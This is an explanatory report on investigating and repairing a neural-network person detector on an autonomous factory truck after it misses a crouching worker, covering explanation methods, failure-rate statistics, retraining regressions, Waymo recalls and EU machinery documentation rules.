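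The researchers tested the method on six networks for tasks such as judging where a driver is looking. Each network had made between 506 and 5,371 errors on its test images. The method produced 14 to 20 groups of errors for five of the networks, and 71 for the sixth, which locates points on a face. An engineer who looks at five images per group would examine 80 of the images the gaze network got wrong, instead of all 5,371.

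The truck's manufacturer may have only one incident, with no others to group it with. It would first have to collect other misses by the network from staged tests, simulation or the near-miss recordings that the scanner triggered the truck to save.

A manufacturer that buys its person detector may also have no access to the network's internal layers. To work without that access, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*, group the failures by what the images look like. They use a different network, already trained on general photographs, to extract visual features from each image, and then compare those features.

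The same research team later compared 99 versions of these methods in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023). The team created the failures itself, so it knew their causes. It blurred or darkened images, added noise, covered mouths with hands and put unfamiliar objects on car seats. For each group of failures, it measured purity, the share of images with the group's most common cause. Versions that used general visual features had a median purity of 80%, and the best reached 95%. The median was 65% for a set of alternatives that included the internal heat maps.

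Attaoui and colleagues think the heat maps did worse because they mainly capture which pixels drove the output, while blur, noise and darkness affect every pixel. Two blurred faces can end up in different groups because one has a shadow on the mouth and the other on the eyes. Heat maps may do poorly in the truck's case too, since low sun also changes the whole image. The better method, however, never examines the network that failed, so it can suggest when that network fails but not how the failure comes about.

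A name for a group, such as "crouching in low sun", is still too vague for a risk estimate. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) then used a simulator to turn groups into explicit conditions. Their program searches the simulator for varied images that belong to a group and make the network fail, then for similar images that the network handles correctly. A second program looks for simulator settings that separate the two sets. It might find that the network fails when the driver's head is turned more than 60 degrees and the angle of the light is above 45 degrees. Under the conditions found this way, the network's accuracy fell by up to 80%.

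For the truck, a condition like "sun lower than 15 degrees, and person less than 1 metre tall in the image" would be valuable because the manufacturer could look up how often the sun is that low at each site and ask how often people crouch there. However, the search can only return conditions that the simulator has settings for. If the real cause was the sheen of a wet jacket and the simulator has no wet jackets, the search will return some other condition that fits.

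Engineers still use such groups. *CAFD* (2026) uses them to estimate how many distinct faults a test has uncovered, since one fault can cause many failures. The number of groups depends partly on a setting. *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) groups failures by the similarity of the activity inside the network, and raising the required similarity from 0.95 to 0.99 increased the number of groups for one testing tool from 5,910 to 6,590. The same tools found the most groups at every setting tested, so the counts are useful for comparing tools. A manufacturer should be more careful about presenting a count to an authority as the exact number of kinds of failure in its network.

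### Randomising the network

A heat map that outlines the worker's body is weak evidence of how the truck's network made its decision, however convincing it looks, because a simple edge detector would outline the body too. An edge detector only marks sudden changes in brightness. It uses no information about people and has no connection to the truck's network.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests to catch this. In the first, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recalculated the heat map after each step. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a heat map that hardly changes cannot have depended on what the network had learned. In the second, they trained a new network on the same images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, and compared its heat maps with those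 of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test, but some widely used methods failed. Guided backpropagation, and a combination of it with GradCAM, produced nearly the same map however many layers were randomised.

With integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, the signs of the values changed almost as soon as the group randomised the top layers, so a numerical comparison could distinguish the trained network from the randomised one. But the maps still looked much the same, and the outline of a bird remained recognisable after the group had randomised several blocks of layers. This is probably because both methods multiply by the image itself, which keeps its outline visible in the map. An investigator who judged these maps by eye could easily have accepted one from a network that had learned nothing.

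Later work has refined the test more than replaced it. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that the outcome depends on how the weights are randomised. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to networks that locate objects in images, which are closer to the truck's network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier built to produce its own heat maps without a separate method. Its developers still used the 2018 test to check the maps, which changed a lot when the weights were random. They took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model uses.

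The test doesn't establish that conclusion, because a map can depend heavily on the weights and still misrepresent what the network does with them. The gradient in the glare example, for instance, depends on the weights but leaves out the glare. Failing the test is a good reason to discard a method, but passing it only justifies further testing.

The truck's manufacturer should run the first test before any incident. It can be done in an afternoon with only the network, a few hundred images and the explanation software. The second test takes longer because it requires training another network.

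### Changing what the map highlights

The next check is to change the feature named in the explanation and run the network again. If the jacket caused the miss, the same scene with a different jacket should get a higher score.

Researchers have often failed to test their explanations. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how people had used heat maps to explain networks that play video games. These networks are controllers, like the truck's, in that each action affects the next image. Of 90 papers, 11 relied on heat maps for claims about a network's behaviour. Those 11 papers contained 46 such claims, only three of which were tested with a further experiment.

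The group then tested three claims of its own, one of them about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A good tactic is to open a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball behind it. Heat maps often light up around the tunnel, so people had inferred that the network had learned to aim at it. Atrey and colleagues moved the wall and its tunnel sideways. If the network had learned to aim at tunnels, the bright patch should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as strong. Instead, it weakened when they moved the wall left and strengthened when they moved it right. Mirroring the whole scene did not restore it. The brightness depended on the tunnel's location, so the general claim about tunnels was wrong.

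In the second game, Amidar, the player walks along paths while avoiding enemies. The on-screen score was often as bright on the heat map as the player's figure, which suggested that the network used the score as a guide. The group altered the displayed score in four ways, for example by freezing it or setting it to random numbers. The changes made the network play worse by different amounts, so the display did affect its play. But the heat maps stayed almost the same, and the correlation between the change in performance and the change in brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27. Someone with only the heat maps could not have told the harmful changes from the fairly harmless ones.

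The third claim was that enemies become brighter as they come closer. The group had thought so after watching the game. When it measured 1,000 frames, it found no consistent relationship, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on their brightness.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that heat maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but poor for confirming them. They studied two simple games and one type of network, so the failure rates they found don't transfer to a truck, but their procedure does. It requires a claim, such as "the network misses people in yellow jackets", and an experiment that would show if the claim is false.

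How the investigator changes the scene also matters. Painting a grey square over the jacket is easy, and many explanation methods do something similar internally, but the score may then change because of the square, which would never appear in a real factory image. Atrey and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the state of the game and letting the game draw a normal picture. The truck's manufacturer can do the same in a simulator, or place a dummy wearing a blue jacket in the real aisle at the same hour.

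If the score stays near 0.2 with the blue jacket, yellow was not necessary for this miss, even though the heat map highlighted the jacket. If the score rises to 0.7, the colour made a difference in that scene, but the investigator still has to test yellow jackets in other light and on people who are standing. The search described earlier for the obstacles behind a simulated crash also works by removing obstacles and rerunning the simulation.

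### Comparing methods and repeating them

Investigators might also hope to gain confidence by using several methods and trusting what they agree on. All of the following explanations are for the same missed person in the two-input network:

| Method | Contrast | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient-times-input | 1.2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, compared with a blank image | +0.65 | −0.45 |
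| Shapley values, compared with a blank image | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Integrated gradients, compared with the detected person | −0.6 | 0 |
| Shapley values, compared with the detected person | −0.45 | −0.15 |

The methods give conflicting results on whether height mattered and on whether the contrast helped or hurt, even though this network has only two inputs and two units and every row in the table is calculated correctly.

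Explanation methods also conflict in practice. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Almost always, 22 of them applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. Most considered it a conflict if the methods named different inputs as the most important, or disagreed on whether an input pushed the result up or down. They paid little attention to the exact values, since different methods use different scales. The researchers also compared six methods on four datasets and found that they frequently disagreed.

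Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. An accident investigator under pressure to name a cause would have the same freedom to choose. The manufacturer would be wise to write down, before any incident, which methods, settings and comparison image it will use.

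*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains networks so that different explanation methods agree more. This could make explanations less confusing, but methods that agree can still miss the same factor, as gradient and gradient-times-input both miss the glare. This training also has to happen before the safety tests, because it produces a new network that needs its own evidence.

Disagreement between explanation methods is more informative than agreement. If two methods measure the same thing using the same comparison image but highlight different parts of the scene, at least one of them is a poor basis for a repair.

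Methods that sample combinations of pixels can give a different answer each time, so the investigator should run them several times and discard findings that appear in only some runs. The 23 images of the worker look nearly identical to a human viewer, and the network missed him in all of them. If the explanation attributes the miss to the jacket in one image, the floor in the next and a pallet in the third, those details probably had nothing to do with a miss that lasted more than two seconds.

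### A mathematical limit on attribution

Some of these difficulties follow from the way the methods divide up a score, so better software will not remove them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties that most people would want. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the actual score and the comparison score. It is linear if each input gets the value it would get on its own whenever the inputs act separately. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

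The theorem concerns an investigator who uses only the attribution to infer how the network responds to changes in one input near the actual image. For networks flexible enough to be useful, the investigator cannot be sure of doing better than guessing.

An example with a single input shows why. Suppose two networks take contrast as their only input, and both give a score of zero at the comparison point, a contrast of zero. The first network's score is always a third of the contrast. The second's equals the contrast up to 0.4, then falls at the same rate. At a contrast of 0.6, both give a score of 0.2, so any complete method must assign +0.2 to contrast for both networks. But raising the contrast slightly increases the first network's score and lowers the second's. A repair that brightened the worker's jacket would therefore help with the first network and do harm with the second, even though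 their attributions are identical.

The general proof works the same way. For any network, there is another that does the opposite near the image but also behaves differently further away, in such a way that the attribution is the same. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which depends only on what the network does right next to the image. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes but may be useless for larger ones.

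A proof about all possible networks could be irrelevant to the ones that training produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output responds to that input at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, including the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, no method was much better than guessing.

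The image results are worse than an investigator would see in practice, because the group asked about single pixels. Someone investigating the truck would ask about a whole object, such as a jacket. Those questions may be easier to answer, though the theorem also applies to groups of inputs.

The group proposes running the network many times with the input changed, instead of relying on inference. It calculated how many runs are needed to find out whether changing an input by 5% can change the output by more than 1%, for networks whose output never changes faster than their input. With a single input, five random trials give a better than 90% chance of detecting such an effect. With ten inputs that change together, it takes roughly 20,000 trials. At that rate of growth, 20 inputs would require about 200 million.

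At ten images a second, the truck's own computer could do 20,000 runs in 33 minutes. The method is therefore practical for a short list of things that an engineer can name and vary, such as the height of the sun, the colour of the jacket and the worker's posture, but hopeless for a million separate pixels. Someone has to supply the list, and heat maps and failure groups are probably most useful in an investigation as quick ways to find candidates for it, which the repeated runs can then test.

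### Research on neurons and mechanisms

The methods described so far use the network's inner workings to score inputs or sort failures. Interpretability researchers try to describe those workings directly, by finding out what individual units, or neurons, respond to and how they combine. If that succeeded for the truck, an investigator could read the record of the computation almost like a program.

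TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) describes a simple form of this, in which an expert inspects pictures of a network's internal layers to work out how features of the input affect the output. According to the report, if AI were explainable enough, developers could assure the safety of learned functions much as they do for conventional functions under existing standards. But in 2024 it was still impractical to require every class II system, the kind that needs methods beyond those standards, to explain its decisions sufficiently.

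Knowing what each neuron does is only part of an explanation. In the two-input network, neither unit alone accounts for the missed person. The same limit would apply to the truck's network even if researchers found one clear function for every neuron and the record could list a few hundred active neurons, with names like "reflective strip" or "bent knee", instead of a million pixel values.

### Explanations that cover part of the network

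Even a correct finding about the inside of a network can mislead if it covers only some of the layers. TR 5469 is fairly positive about partial methods. It describes heat maps of internal units as useful for understanding decisions, and expects explanations to help with analysis after an incident if the manufacturer has recorded the input and can reproduce it. It also mentions the more ambitious option of extracting what a network has learned and writing it as conventional software, which engineers can then assess in the usual way.

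But according to the report, an explanation of the middle layers is not enough to show that a network behaves safely, because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate it. Suppose researchers find a unit halfway through the truck's network and confirm, through thorough testing in the ways described above, that it responds to people, including those who are crouching. Its output for the recorded images of the incident is 0.9. These findings would not justify the manufacturer telling the factory that the network reliably recognises crouching workers and that something else must have gone wrong.

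Now suppose that a later layer, which nobody has studied, combines this unit with one that responds to glare:

score = max(0, person − 0.7 × glare)

Everything the researchers said about the middle layer was true, but with the glare at its maximum of 1, the score is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 and the truck keeps going.

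## Correcting the network and revising the risk estimate

After the accident with the crouching worker, the manufacturer has to check whether its claim about the dangerous failure rate still holds, then decide what to change. Suppose its trucks had operated for 3.0 million hours by then, and this was their only dangerous failure.

### One failure in 3.0 million hours

Without a failure, 3.0 million hours would have been just enough to support PL d. One failure raises the 95% upper limit on the rate from 3.0/*N* to 4.74/*N*:

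4.74 / 3.0 million hours ≈ 1.6 in 1 million per hour

The record now supports only PL c. If the manufacturer learns nothing about the cause, it needs another 1.74 million hours without a failure, for a total of 4.74 million, to support PL d again. With 25 trucks, that would take about 17 years of testing.

The truck may still meet PL d despite the accident. One failure in 3.0 million hours is an average of 0.33 per million hours, well within the limit. A truck whose true rate is half the limit has a 78% chance of failing at least once in that time. However, the manufacturer can no longer show that the truck meets PL d.

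Prior evidence helps less than one might expect. The earlier prior put 90% on a rate of 1 failure in 10 million hours and 10% on a rate just above the PL d limit. Starting from that prior, an assessor would be 99.3% confident in the lower rate after 3.0 million hours without a failure, but 93.0% confident if one failure occurred in that time.

A more cautious assessor might say only that the rate probably lies between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. The least favourable prior then puts the whole 90% at 1 in 100 million, and confidence in PL d falls to 64%. Assuming a better truck lowers confidence because a truck that good would hardly ever have failed, which makes the failure stronger evidence for the bad rate.

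### What an explanation is worth

Suppose the manufacturer shows that the truck misses people only when low sun shines through an open door. The trucks spent 0.1% of their hours in that condition, and factories can keep them out of it in future. The manufacturer can then remove those 3,000 hours from the record, along with the failure. The remaining 2,997,000 hours contain no failures and again support a limit of 1.0 in 1 million, just inside PL d. Without the explanation, the manufacturer would have needed another 1.74 million hours of testing.

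If nobody can explain the miss, the manufacturer has no condition to exclude, and the limit stays at 1.6 in 1 million. A vague explanation lowers the limit less than a precise one, because it excludes more hours without a miss.

| Share of hours the manufacturer excludes | Hours left | Failures left | Upper limit per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cause unknown) | 3.0 million | 1 | 1.58 |
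| 0.1% | 2.997 million | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 2.7 million | 0 | 1.11 |
| 37% | 1.89 million | 0 | 1.59 |

The exclusion also has to work in practice. Inside the excluded condition, the truck failed once in 3,000 hours, so its failure rate there could be as high as 1.6 failures per 1,000 hours, about 16 times the highest rate PL a allows. If staff forget to close the door one time in ten, the trucks still spend 0.01% of their hours in the glare. That could add 0.16 failures per million hours, enough to push the total back over the PL d limit. A sensor that stops the truck when the door is open would be safer than an instruction to close it.

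### Conditions chosen after the event

This calculation is easy to abuse. A network with a true rate of 3 in 1 million would typically fail nine times in 3.0 million hours. After each failure, the manufacturer could find some detail of the scene, such as a yellow jacket next to a blue pallet, that is present 0.1% of the time. Excluding the hours with any of these nine details leaves 2.973 million hours without a failure and an apparent limit of about 1.0 in 1 million. If the details had nothing to do with the failures, the true rate is still about 3 in 1 million.

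A match between the failure and a suspected condition would be stronger evidence if the manufacturer had listed that condition before the sale, because a condition chosen after a failure always fits it. With ten conditions on the list, each present 0.1% of the time, an unrelated failure would have at most a 1% chance of occurring while one of them was present.

New tests can partly make up for the missing list. The manufacturer writes down the condition it suspects, then tests it in encounters that played no part in choosing it. Suppose it stages 60 encounters with a crouching dummy and the door open to low sun, and 60 that are identical except that the door is closed. The network misses 12 dummies, all with the door open. If the door made no difference, the chance of all 12 misses falling in that group would be less than 1 in 4,000.

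Such a test shows that glare matters, but the calculation also assumes that glare is the only cause, which is much harder to test. If the network detected everyone in 30,000 varied encounters without low sun, the manufacturer could claim a miss rate below 1 in 10,000. At two encounters an hour, PL d allows only 1 in 2 million. The claim therefore still depends mostly on the old hours, and a strict assessor might count only those driven after the manufacturer named the condition.

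### Acting before the cause is known

The manufacturer can't wait for all these tests. Under the EU Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer with "reason to believe" that a machine does not conform to the regulation must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. If the machine presents a risk to people, the manufacturer must also inform the national authorities at once. Withdrawal keeps unsold trucks from reaching customers, and a recall aims to get sold trucks back. The regulation doesn't specify whether one unexplained accident is reason enough. A manufacturer would be unwise to argue that it isn't when a worker has been injured and the record no longer supports the required performance level.

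Adding a safeguard may be the quickest way to keep the trucks working. To reduce the upper limit from 1.6 to below 1 in 1 million, a laser scanner would need to stop the truck in only about 37% of the cases where the network misses someone. Stopping it in half of them would reduce the limit to 0.8. As before, these figures hold only if the conditions that make the network miss people don't usually make the scanner miss them too.

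It can also temporarily restrict the operating conditions, perhaps more broadly than the eventual explanation requires. Waymo did this with its driverless taxis in 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. While Waymo was developing a repair, it tightened the weather limits and updated the cars' maps. All affected cars had these changes by 20 April, according to NHTSA.

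### Retraining and regressions

The obvious permanent repair is to add the 23 images of the worker to the training set and retrain the network. The new network will probably detect him in those images. But it may have learned only to recognise that jacket beside that pallet, so the manufacturer has to test it on new people, jackets and pallets under the same lighting.

Retraining can also make the network miss people whom it used to detect. The two-input network shows how. Suppose retraining changes the offset in the first unit from −1 to −0.6 and halves the weight of the second:

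score = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.6) + 0.5 × max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

The missed person, with a contrast of 0.6 and a height of 0.5, now scores 0.55 instead of 0.2, and the truck stops. At that contrast, the old network detected people only in the lowest and highest tenths of the image. The new network detects everyone above a height of 0.4, which is three times as much of the height range as the old one covered. But it now misses everyone in the lowest tenth. A person at height 0.05 used to score 0.55 and now scores about 0.33.

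A negative flip is a case that the old version of a network got right and the new version gets wrong. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens when developers retrain an image classifier with additional categories. On ImageNet, 9.15% of the test images from the old categories flipped, or about one in eight of those the old network had classified correctly.

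In another of their ImageNet updates, the error rate on the old categories fell from 25.6% to 22.3%. The new network corrected the old one's errors on about 9.4% of the images but misclassified 6.1% that the old one had got right. Anyone looking only at accuracy would have approved the new network without seeing these new errors.

Adding categories makes negative flips especially likely, so a truck manufacturer that only adds more pictures of people could expect fewer of them. Developers can also train the new network to avoid negative flips. Ricci and colleagues had it imitate the old network where that network was right, and adjusted the training to protect the old categories. This reduced negative flips from 9.15% to about 6%.

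The manufacturer should therefore compare the two networks case by case. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives an example of two updates with the same net effect on accuracy, where one breaks one case in ten and the other breaks three in ten. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked in language models for warning signs, such as low confidence or a large change between the versions' outputs, that would predict which cases an update will break. It found none that works everywhere.

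### Tracing the miss to the training data

Before retraining, the manufacturer may want to know whether the network missed the worker because it was trained on too few images of people crouching in low sun. It could train 20 networks on the original images and 20 on the same images plus 2,000 of other people crouching in low sun. Each group needs several networks because the random seed also affects the result, and both should use the same 20 seeds. If 15 networks in the first group miss the worker and only two in the second do, the shortage is a well-supported cause, but not the only one, since five networks detected him without the extra images.

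Attaoui and colleagues used groups of similar failures to decide which images to add to the training set. Their program searches a pool of unlabelled images for ones that resemble each group, and engineers label only those before retraining. In tests on six networks, this improved results by up to 35% over the original networks. The improvement shows that the selected images were useful, but not that the engineers had correctly identified what caused each group of failures.

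### Changing the weights directly

Engineers can try to change only the weights responsible for the failure instead of retraining the whole network. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at Fujitsu to do this on a network that sorts pictures of cars into seven classes. The team had 10,186 images and wanted to correct errors on certain kinds of picture, such as those of partly hidden cars, without causing new errors.

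Their method calculates how strongly each weight in a layer affects the results for the failed images and for the correctly classified ones, then selects the weights that matter a great deal for the failures but not for the successes. A search program tries many new values for those weights, rewarding each image that a change corrects and penalising each one that it newly misclassifies. The group tried 66 combinations of settings and ran each ten times.

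For partly hidden cars, the group kept overall accuracy from falling, but some images still regressed from right to wrong. For pictures of the front or back of a car, it found settings that avoided regressions, but accuracy hardly improved. When the group allowed no regressions on either the training or the test images, the method typically corrected one image or none. Some settings left the weights almost unchanged.

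Nakagawa and colleagues also stress that a repair can use only known data, so nobody can guarantee that it won't cause new errors on unknown images. The crouching worker might resemble their harder case, because people can be partly hidden in many ways.

The full version of the method also uses the network's training history to find weights that changed when the network began to get an image wrong. Fujitsu had not kept that history, so the group had to use a simplified version. A truck manufacturer can avoid this problem by saving copies of the network at intervals during training.

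A larger comparison, *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025), found similar results across 16 methods. Some retrain the whole network, and these corrected the most errors. Others change single layers or units. All the methods became less effective as networks became more complex, and none achieved the best repair while also improving accuracy and preserving other properties, such as robustness and correct behaviour in cases that already worked.

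You and colleagues also report that companies had not adopted these methods, partly because researchers had tested them inconsistently. Some had repaired networks using part of the test set. A truck manufacturer would make the same mistake if it trained the network on the incident images and then presented its new scores on those images as evidence that the repair had worked.

### Whether the old test hours still count

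Strictly speaking, retraining the network restarts the count. The manufacturer would then have no statistical support for any performance level, even though it has probably improved the network. It has a few ways to avoid losing all the earlier evidence.

If the manufacturer saved the images from each encounter, it can run them through the new network. Three seconds of images from each of the 6.0 million encounters come to 180 million images, or 180 terabytes. A computer that processes 1,000 images a second could finish in about two days and list every person the old network detected but the new one missed.

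The replay is strong evidence as long as the new network detects people at least as early as the old one did. If it detects someone later, the truck would have been closer to them, and the recording no longer shows what the camera would have captured. The replay is also no longer an independent test if the manufacturer trains on those encounters or tries one network after another until one passes. The manufacturer should set some of the recordings aside and use them only once, to test the final version.

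Another option is to keep the old network running next to the new one and stop the truck if either detects a person. The pair detects everyone the old network would have detected in the same image, so the old record still applies, with its limit of 1.6 in 1 million. This doesn't restore PL d on its own, but every additional clean hour counts towards the 1.74 million hours still needed. The drawbacks are more false alarms and twice the computation, and the manufacturer has to check that the extra work doesn't delay the brake command. Ricci and colleagues also raise the problem of extra computation when they discuss combining several networks to reduce negative flips.

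The manufacturer could also try to apply the old evidence to the new network with conservative Bayesian inference, as researchers did for a car moving from winter to summer driving. But it would first need good reason to believe that the new network is no worse than the old one, and a higher average accuracy isn't enough.

### Waymo's freeway recalls

Waymo went through much of this cycle in 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it made some operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Similar errors by so many cars on one day are what one would expect from a systematic fault in shared software.

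Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could identify and address the root causes. It attributed the problem to cars giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", which does not specify how much each contributed. The remedy was new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June, and had updated all 3,871 affected cars by 29 June.

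The recall report lists these improvements as evidence of the repair but contains no test results. In its notice for the school-bus recall, Waymo told NHTSA only that it had installed the software "following successful validation", without saying how many encounters it had tested. That release also changed other aspects of how the cars behave around school buses, so even a clear fall in incidents would not have shown which change was responsible.

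The freeway problem came back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes marked as closed by cones. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

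California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. The new recall covers 4,488 cars, and its remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. Waymo can be sure without validation that this will keep them out of closed freeway lanes, whatever caused the incidents. With its software changes, Waymo twice learned from new incidents that a change had not been enough. The later incidents may have had different causes from those in spring, though, and the June software may still have prevented many others.

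The Austin school district had wanted a similar restriction for school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that its cars would obey the law. The district repeated its request in January, when it had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

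### When a change counts as a "substantial modification"

In Europe, changing a truck that is already in service can raise a further legal question. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the duties of a manufacturer for the modified machine, including a new conformity assessment. The European Union defines the term by several conditions, all of which have to be met:

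- Someone changes the machine, physically or digitally, after its sale or first use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The new or increased risk requires either guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the safety control system, or additional measures for stability or mechanical strength.

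A software update can therefore qualify, but most repairs after an incident probably won't. Keeping the truck out of a sunny aisle doesn't qualify because it adds no risk. Adding a scanner to an otherwise unchanged truck modifies the control system, but it doesn't qualify either, because the change didn't create the risk that the scanner addresses.

Retraining is less clear. If the new network misses people near the bottom of the image whom the old one detected, it has increased an existing risk. If the manufacturer then has to add a scanner and connect it to the stop function, the retraining also meets the last condition. The outcome depends on whether the manufacturer "foresaw or planned" the retraining. An authority might ask what the manufacturer had planned when it sold the truck, although one could argue that a manufacturer always plans its own updates. It would be safer to describe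 future updates in the technical documentation before the sale, including what may change and which tests a new network must pass.

The definition also excludes some updates that increase a risk. If the manufacturer could offset the additional misses by lowering the truck's speed, without new protective devices, the update would not be a substantial modification. The manufacturer would still have to correct a machine that does not conform and take account of design changes in series production, so new trucks built with the retrained network must themselves meet the requirements.

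A customer is more likely to make a substantial modification by accident. Suppose a factory changes a software setting to raise the truck's top speed from 2 to 3 metres per second, a change the manufacturer never planned for. The truck now needs more than twice the distance to stop, so the factory has to connect a longer-range scanner to the stop function. The factory then takes on a manufacturer's duties for that truck, including assessing the risk from a neural network that it did not train and may not be able to inspect.

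## Documenting the residual risk and answering for it

Once the manufacturer has revised its estimate, it has to write down what risk remains, for the authorities and for the factories that use the truck. If the truck injures someone, a court may read the same documents.

### The technical file

Annex IV of the Machinery Regulation lists the technical documentation that a manufacturer must draw up, and the manufacturer must keep it available to national authorities for at least ten years after the sale. These items matter most for the truck's network:

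| Item in Annex IV | What it means for the truck |
|---|---|
| Description and intended use | Aisles, lighting, speed, load and how often people cross the truck's path |
| Risk assessment | The requirements that apply, the protective measure for each and, "when appropriate", the residual risks |
| Standards and other specifications | How the manufacturer assessed the network where no harmonised standard covers it |
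| Test reports and calculations | Hours, encounters, failures and the resulting upper limit on the failure rate |
| Capabilities and limitations of the system | The network, its training images, and how the manufacturer developed and validated it |
| Source code or programming logic | Only if an authority gives reasons for needing it to check compliance |
| Measures for series production | How the manufacturer keeps later trucks, and their networks, within the law |

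The item on capabilities and limitations covers any "sensor-fed" machine whose safety depends on sensor data, so it applies to the truck whether or not a frozen network counts as "self-evolving".

The item on source code fits a neural network badly. The European Union defines source code as software written in a programming language so that it is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". This definition covers the program that runs the network, but hardly the millions of parameters that determine whether the truck stops. "Programming logic" might include them, though the regulation doesn't define that term. An authority that wants to rerun the network should ask for the parameters explicitly.

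### Information for users

The factory gets the instructions for use but has no right to the technical file. The instructions must describe the residual risks and what the factory has to do about them. Sales literature must not contradict the instructions on safety, so a manufacturer can't advertise that a truck detects everyone if the manual says it doesn't.

Whenever a manufacturer states a noise level, the European Union requires it to give the uncertainty and describe the operating conditions and the measuring method. Manufacturers must also describe residual risks, but the rules do not require the same detail. The noise rule would be a good model for reporting how often a truck fails to detect people.

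One provision in Annex III comes close to requiring explanations. Where relevant, machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying autonomy must communicate their planned actions to operators, "such as what it is going to do and why". If this applied to the truck, a display reading "slowing for a person" might satisfy it. That display would not have helped the crouching worker, because the network never detected him and so there was no planned slowdown to display.

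### Why a warning needs a known condition

"May not detect people in dust" can be a good warning about a laser scanner, because engineers can blow dust at the scanner, measure how much stops it from detecting people, and tell the factory what to look for. The same kind of warning about the network would be a guess, because the manufacturer has only one miss to go on, and the glare, the jacket, the crouch or something else could have caused it.

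Naming a condition also suggests that the truck is reliable in all others. Suppose the manufacturer warns of low sun, and a factory hangs curtains in all its doorways. If glare causes nine misses in ten, the curtains remove 90% of the risk. But if glare causes none of them, the curtains don't reduce the risk, and people may take less care around the truck than before.

A warning that doesn't specify when the failure may occur, such as "may fail to stop for a person", is true but of little use to the factory. The factory could keep people out of the aisles, but that would make the truck's ability to detect them unnecessary.

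### An unsound and a sound entry

Suppose that after the accident the manufacturer adds a laser scanner that can stop the truck from full speed, along with the speed cap near pallets described earlier. An unsound entry in the instructions might read:

> The truck detects people using artificial intelligence proven in 3 million hours of operation. In rare cases, dust, low sun or unusual postures may impair detection. Operators must remain attentive at all times.

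The manufacturer has not shown that any of the three conditions affects the network, and a reader will assume the list is complete. "Proven in 3 million hours" leaves out the accident. Crouching beside a pallet is ordinary work, so calling it unusual blames the worker. In the last sentence, the manufacturer asks the operator to pay attention, but the truck has no operator.

A sound entry could read:

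> For the last 2 metres before a pallet, the truck partly switches off its laser scanner and moves at up to 0.3 metres per second. Assume it will not stop for a person in this area. The camera system has failed to detect a person in plain view, and we do not know why. This could happen again in any light and with any clothing or posture. The truck could crush a foot or pin a person against the pallet. Mark the area on the floor, keep people out while the truck approaches, and provide safety shoes.

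This entry uses the truck's position and speed, which the factory can observe. It records the cause as unknown, and its conclusion is the cautious one. The technical file would add the figures: one dangerous failure in 3.0 million hours when the camera alone stopped the truck, a 95% upper limit of 1.6 such failures per million hours, and at most two encounters an hour. The scanner needs separate entries for thick dust and for people who step out less than 1.5 metres ahead of the truck.

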